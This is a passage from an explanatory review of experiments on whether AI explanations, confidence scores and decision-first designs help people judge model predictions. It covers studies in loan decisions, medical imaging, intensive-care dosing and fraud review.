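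Explanations therefore helped most when the mazes were hard but when the biographies were easy. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two tasks are hard in different ways. A hard maze takes longer to solve, but anyone can see that a line crosses a wall. Reading a hard biography for longer may not settle which of several plausible answers is right. Importance scores usually leave people with this second problem, so making the scores simpler or quicker to read would not be enough.

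The bonus experiment also suggests that laboratory studies may exaggerate over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues paid an extra £0.01 for each right answer, and the bird experiment paid its online workers an extra $0.05. People who have to answer for a bad loan have more reason to check, but higher stakes can help only if they have something they can usefully check.

### Making people decide first

A lender could also change the procedure by hiding the prediction until the officer has recorded a decision, so that the officer considers the application independently. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which this improved the combined performance of people and the model.

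Deciding first is one example of cognitive forcing, which is designing an interface to interrupt quick judgements and make people think. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, including deciding first, with a simulated AI system that suggested how to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Spillner and colleagues report that these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less.

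The extra effort affects some people more than others. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that participants in the meal experiment who disliked effortful thinking found the task more demanding and generally did worse than those who enjoyed such thinking. A design that works on average could therefore work poorly for some users.

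Deciding before seeing the prediction takes more time, because people answer twice, and it may also increase under-reliance. In the student experiment, people kept a wrong first answer 52 per cent of the time when the model could have corrected it. In the bird experiment, people with AI-only support failed to correct 59 per cent of such answers. Spillner and colleagues found that people were less likely to change an answer they had spent longer on. These figures don't show how much of the under-reliance came from deciding first, because the analyses had no comparison group that saw the predictions immediately.

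### Showing only part of an explanation

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tests partial explanations as a milder way to make people think. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. In both experiments, people received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

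Neither task used importance scores. Someone with part of a path can work out the rest and compare it with the suggestion, and someone with part of a grammatical explanation can apply what they know about the language. A loan officer who sees only three of ten importance scores can't work out the other seven this way, and the hidden scores could include the feature that should raise doubts. A partial explanation probably takes extra work to complete, and that work may lead some people to reject good suggestions.

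### Showing the model's confidence

A developer can also show the model's confidence in each prediction, which is quick to read. Cau and Spano studied this with 288 people who decided whether to approve eight loans. One group had no help. The other five saw a prediction, the model's confidence in it and the model's stated accuracy of 83 per cent. Four of these five groups also saw some kind of explanation.

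When the model's confidence was high, people found decisions easier, and their odds of following its prediction were about 3.4 times as high as when its confidence was low. SHAP scores did not significantly raise accuracy (p = 0.035, against the study's threshold of 0.01). No type of explanation significantly changed how people responded to the model's confidence.

The model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy in this experiment. The researchers had deliberately included more errors than usual, and the model was right in two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. People trusted the high-confidence predictions more, which encouraged them to over-rely on the model in those cases and under-rely on it in the low-confidence ones. Everyone who saw predictions also saw the model's confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done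 better without it.

Confidence is still easier for a lender to test than an importance score. The lender can take past predictions made with about 80 per cent confidence and calculate what percentage were right. If the figure is closer to 50 per cent, the lender should correct the confidence estimates before showing them to its officers.

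## What happens when professionals use the explanations?

Importance scores have usually added little to what professionals achieve with predictions alone, even though professionals know more about the cases than most of the people in the experiments described so far. A doctor, for example, knows that pneumonia affects the lungs and not the collarbones, and a factory inspector knows what a missing component looks like. The clearest exception comes from a factory, where heatmaps pointed to defects that workers could see for themselves.

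### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

One hope for heatmaps is that doctors will notice when a model relies on something irrelevant and distrust its prediction. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

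Each participant judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model, and three used one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

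Without a model, participants were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how far the predictions moved them from that figure:

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

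With the biased models, people who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than people who didn't (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have raised accuracy somewhat, had no effect or lowered it slightly. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left participants about 4 points less accurate than they were with no model.

These heatmaps correctly showed that the model was using regions outside the lungs, but not what information it was using from them. To see the problem, a doctor had to realise that bones reveal a patient's age and that a model might use age as a shortcut. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Training might therefore help, although a doctor who realises that the model has used age still has to work out the diagnosis without the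 model's help.

### Thirteen changed decisions

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most of them still in training, to grade brain tumours from up to 25 MRI scans each. The surgeons had to choose between glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, and a lower grade. They answered alone, then after seeing the prediction of a model that was 88 per cent accurate, and a third time after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. Jin and colleagues had picked SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it did best on their test of faithfulness. They recorded every change of answer, so it is possible to count the cases where heatmaps helped or hurt.

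The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with predictions and 88.5 per cent with heatmaps as well. The last step was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). Their 759 decisions at each stage divide up like this:

| | Alone | With prediction | With heatmap added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, surgeon right | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Model right, surgeon wrong | 94 | 58 | 54 |
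| Model wrong, surgeon right | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Model wrong, surgeon wrong | 39 | 47 | 46 |

The model's predictions led surgeons to correct 36 errors and to abandon 8 correct answers. The heatmaps then changed only 13 decisions, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. Surgeons agreed with 47 of the model's 89 wrong predictions before seeing the heatmaps and 46 afterwards, so the heatmaps barely affected over-reliance.

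The design may hide some of the heatmaps' effect, since people who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change their minds again. But a small effect is also plausible because, as Jin and colleagues point out, the heatmaps showed which regions mattered without describing any clinical feature that would favour one grade over the other. A surgeon would expect a bright patch over the tumour whichever grade the model predicted.

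Surgeons often chose not to see the explanations. Before showing each heatmap, Jin and colleagues asked whether the surgeon wanted to see it. Of the 35 surgeons, 23 said yes for fewer than 30 per cent of the scans. Five never wanted a heatmap, and three always did. Surgeons were more likely to want one when the model had disagreed with their first answer.

Surgeons who look at the explanation only when they disagree with the model will miss the mistakes they share with it. These shared mistakes made up 39 of their 759 first answers, about 5 per cent. Hospital software that shows explanations only on request would have the same weakness.

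The surgeons' trust in the model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its accuracy figures. After they had used it with heatmaps on 25 scans, their trust was 6.6. The accuracy figures therefore seem to have affected their trust more than the heatmaps did, although the study had no separate group to test this.

### When a heatmap marks the defect

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results for professionals. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected images of 200 circuit boards, with about ten seconds for each. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everybody saw a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the board or lung was to be free of defects. A random half of the participants in each experiment also saw a heatmap.

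Because most of the boards and lungs were normal, Senoner and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on abnormal ones. Heatmaps raised it by 7.7 points among factory workers (interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among radiologists (interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both gains are far larger than the pooled average for explanations. They came about in different ways:

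| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The factory workers became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The gap between how often they followed right predictions and how often they followed wrong ones widened from 79.9 to 95.5 percentage points. The radiologists mainly followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their gap widened only from 30.1 to 32.9 points.

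The figures for wrong predictions come from very few images. The accuracy that Senoner and colleagues report for the AI implies that it was wrong about five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. A different five X-rays might have given a different result.

Radiologists found 90.4 per cent of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so the heatmaps improved their accuracy only on healthy patients. The balanced accuracy implies that they correctly cleared about 68 per cent of the healthy X-rays with the score alone and about 77 per cent with heatmaps. This improvement would spare some patients an unnecessary CT scan.

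The factory heatmaps probably worked well because they highlighted places where a board differed from a faultless one, which workers could check at a glance. A worker can see whether a component is missing from a marked spot, and can ignore the mark if nothing is wrong. This makes the heatmaps much more like a line drawn through a maze, which is also easy to check, than a bar for a missed loan payment. The workers' experience may have mattered less, because online workers with no such experience gained 6.3 points on the same task.

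Dermatologists have also benefited from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9 per cent with predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The researchers designed the explanations to resemble a dermatologist's own, so a plain heatmap might not do as well. The same dermatologists worked under both conditions in separate phases, so growing familiarity with the task may have contributed to the improvement.

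*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a gain, but the researchers gave participants only correct advice, so the study can't show whether explanations would help a clinician reject incorrect advice.

### Drug doses in intensive care

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must decide how much fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions. They did not try to judge which prescriptions were right, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient.

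In one experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. For some patients the doctors had no advice, and for others they saw what their colleagues had prescribed, an AI system's suggested doses, or those doses with the importance of the patient's features. The AI suggestion alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose without advice, compared with 85 when they also saw feature importance. For the vasopressor, the shift was the same with and without feature importance.

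Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5. Their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice, so a hospital can't use such a questionnaire to tell whether explanations are affecting treatment. Some doctors commented that the features listed as important made no physiological sense. The scores may still have been faithful, as with the model that used a patient's age to interpret blood pressure.

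The explanations could have been useful even if they didn't change how closely doctors followed the advice on average. They could have led doctors to follow good advice more closely and bad advice less closely, with the two effects cancelling out. To test this, researchers need to know which advice is good and which is bad.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) wrote such advice themselves for *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and saw safe advice for four and dangerous advice for two. In one dangerous case, the advice was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A screen showed four explanations at once, one of which listed the five most important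 features.

Festor and colleagues asked doctors whether they would stop the machine from giving the suggested dose, and the doctors said yes for 83 per cent of the dangerous suggestions and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92 per cent of clinicians rejecting unsafe advice also includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The doctors could clearly tell the two kinds of advice apart, but this can't be credited to the explanations, because no doctor saw the advice without them. The dangerous doses were also extreme enough for a doctor to reject without knowing how the system had arrived at them.

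Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of these doctors looked (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*). The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was dangerous and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks went to the recommended dose. They looked at an explanation an average of 94 times with dangerous advice and 75 times with safe advice, but there were too few doctors to tell whether this difference was real.

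This suggests that the doctors compared the dose with what they already knew about the patient, rather than searching the explanations for a fault in the system's reasoning. The evidence isn't conclusive, because doctors can look at a chart without using it. Less extreme advice might also have given doctors more reason to study the explanations.

An explanation may do little to protect doctors who can't recognise bad advice from the advice itself. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) cite a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect clinicians from intentionally poor recommendations.

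### What clinicians like

Clinicians often say they like importance scores. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and doctors five artificial patients whom a model had rated as likely to die or need intensive care within a day. For each patient, participants saw Integrated Gradients scores, a set of changes that would have lowered the predicted risk, and a rule that was enough to produce the prediction.

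Participants rated their agreement that each explanation increased their trust in the model, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). Ratings averaged 0.54 for the scores, 0.37 for the changes and 0.30 for the rules. The scores also did best on understanding and had the most influence on which features participants considered important. Most participants (30 of 39) wanted to see only the top few features, and 18 wanted more than one type of explanation.

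Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals make importance scores their main type of explanation. That is reasonable if the aim is to give clinicians what they prefer, but the study didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions. More trust is an improvement only if the model's predictions are reliable, and the model had rated all five patients as high-risk, so participants had no opportunity to distrust a false alarm.

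*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Bergomi and colleagues in which ten clinicians compared several explanations and preferred SHAP 58 per cent of the time. But they went along with the model 86 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it had misclassified.

Like the participants who overestimated their understanding of the loan model, clinicians can think they understand an explanation better than they do. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 ophthalmologists judged their own understanding of six kinds of explanation and often overestimated it.

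### How typical are these results?

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Most of the explanations were heatmaps. The table shows how often the studies that measured an outcome directly reported a positive effect:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical usefulness, mostly as rated by clinicians | 22 | 20 (91%) |
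| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The figure for diagnostic decisions makes explanations look better than they are. The review lists the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent as an example of a positive effect, although nearly all of that rise came from the prediction.

Most of the studies were also small, with ten clinicians or fewer in about two-thirds of them, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. The largest of those eight had 118 participants, but they weren't medical experts. The review does not include the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues or Senoner and colleagues, which were larger than nearly all of the studies it covers and came to different conclusions about heatmaps.

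The more careful studies in the review were less favourable to heatmaps. In one experiment, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the researchers added detail to the explanations. Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment with 92 radiologists, which they left out of the main analysis because it used hand-designed explanations. Heatmaps, with or without added numerical information, did not reduce how often those radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms.

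Explanations in terms that clinicians already use may be more promising. Ten radiologists who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans rated attribution heatmaps poorly and complained that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places. In another study of the same task, seven radiologists responded well to explanations based on clinical concepts and scored the scans more accurately. In a third study, showing 16 readers similar past cases raised their accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples and concepts have given more consistent results than heatmaps. The evidence is thin because few studies compared the types of explanation directly and most had only a handful of participants.

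None of the 51 studies followed patients to see whether they did better. Only four took place in clinical practice or something close to it, and none examined whether clinicians learn over months to use the explanations well or stop looking at them.

### Fraud analysts and a more realistic test

Outside medicine, two studies of fraud analysts reached different conclusions about the same explanation methods. The analysts review transactions, each with a fraud score from a model, and decide which to approve.

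In the first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues used a company's production system to test LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, another method for models built from decision trees. Analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score made them less accurate, and then adding explanations recovered part of the loss. A company could have concluded that it should never show the score without an explanation.

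In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the comparison under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. Three professional analysts who knew the reviewing system saw the data alone, the data with the score, or the data and score with an explanation from one of the three methods. The researchers also planned to compare these explanations with ones from an improvised method, which they expected to do worse. This time they found no evidence that the explanations added anything.

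A simplified test can mislead by measuring the wrong thing. Suppose that explanations lead an analyst to approve four more genuine orders of $20 each but to miss one fraudulent order of $2,000. Over 100 transactions, the analyst makes three more correct decisions, so accuracy rises by three percentage points, but the shop gains $80 in sales and loses $2,000. An experiment that measured only accuracy would favour the explanations even though they lost the shop money.

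The second study included only three analysts, so it can't rule out a modest benefit for other people or other kinds of fraud. It is still the better guide for a company doing similar work, because the company needs to know what explanations add to its own analysts' decisions.
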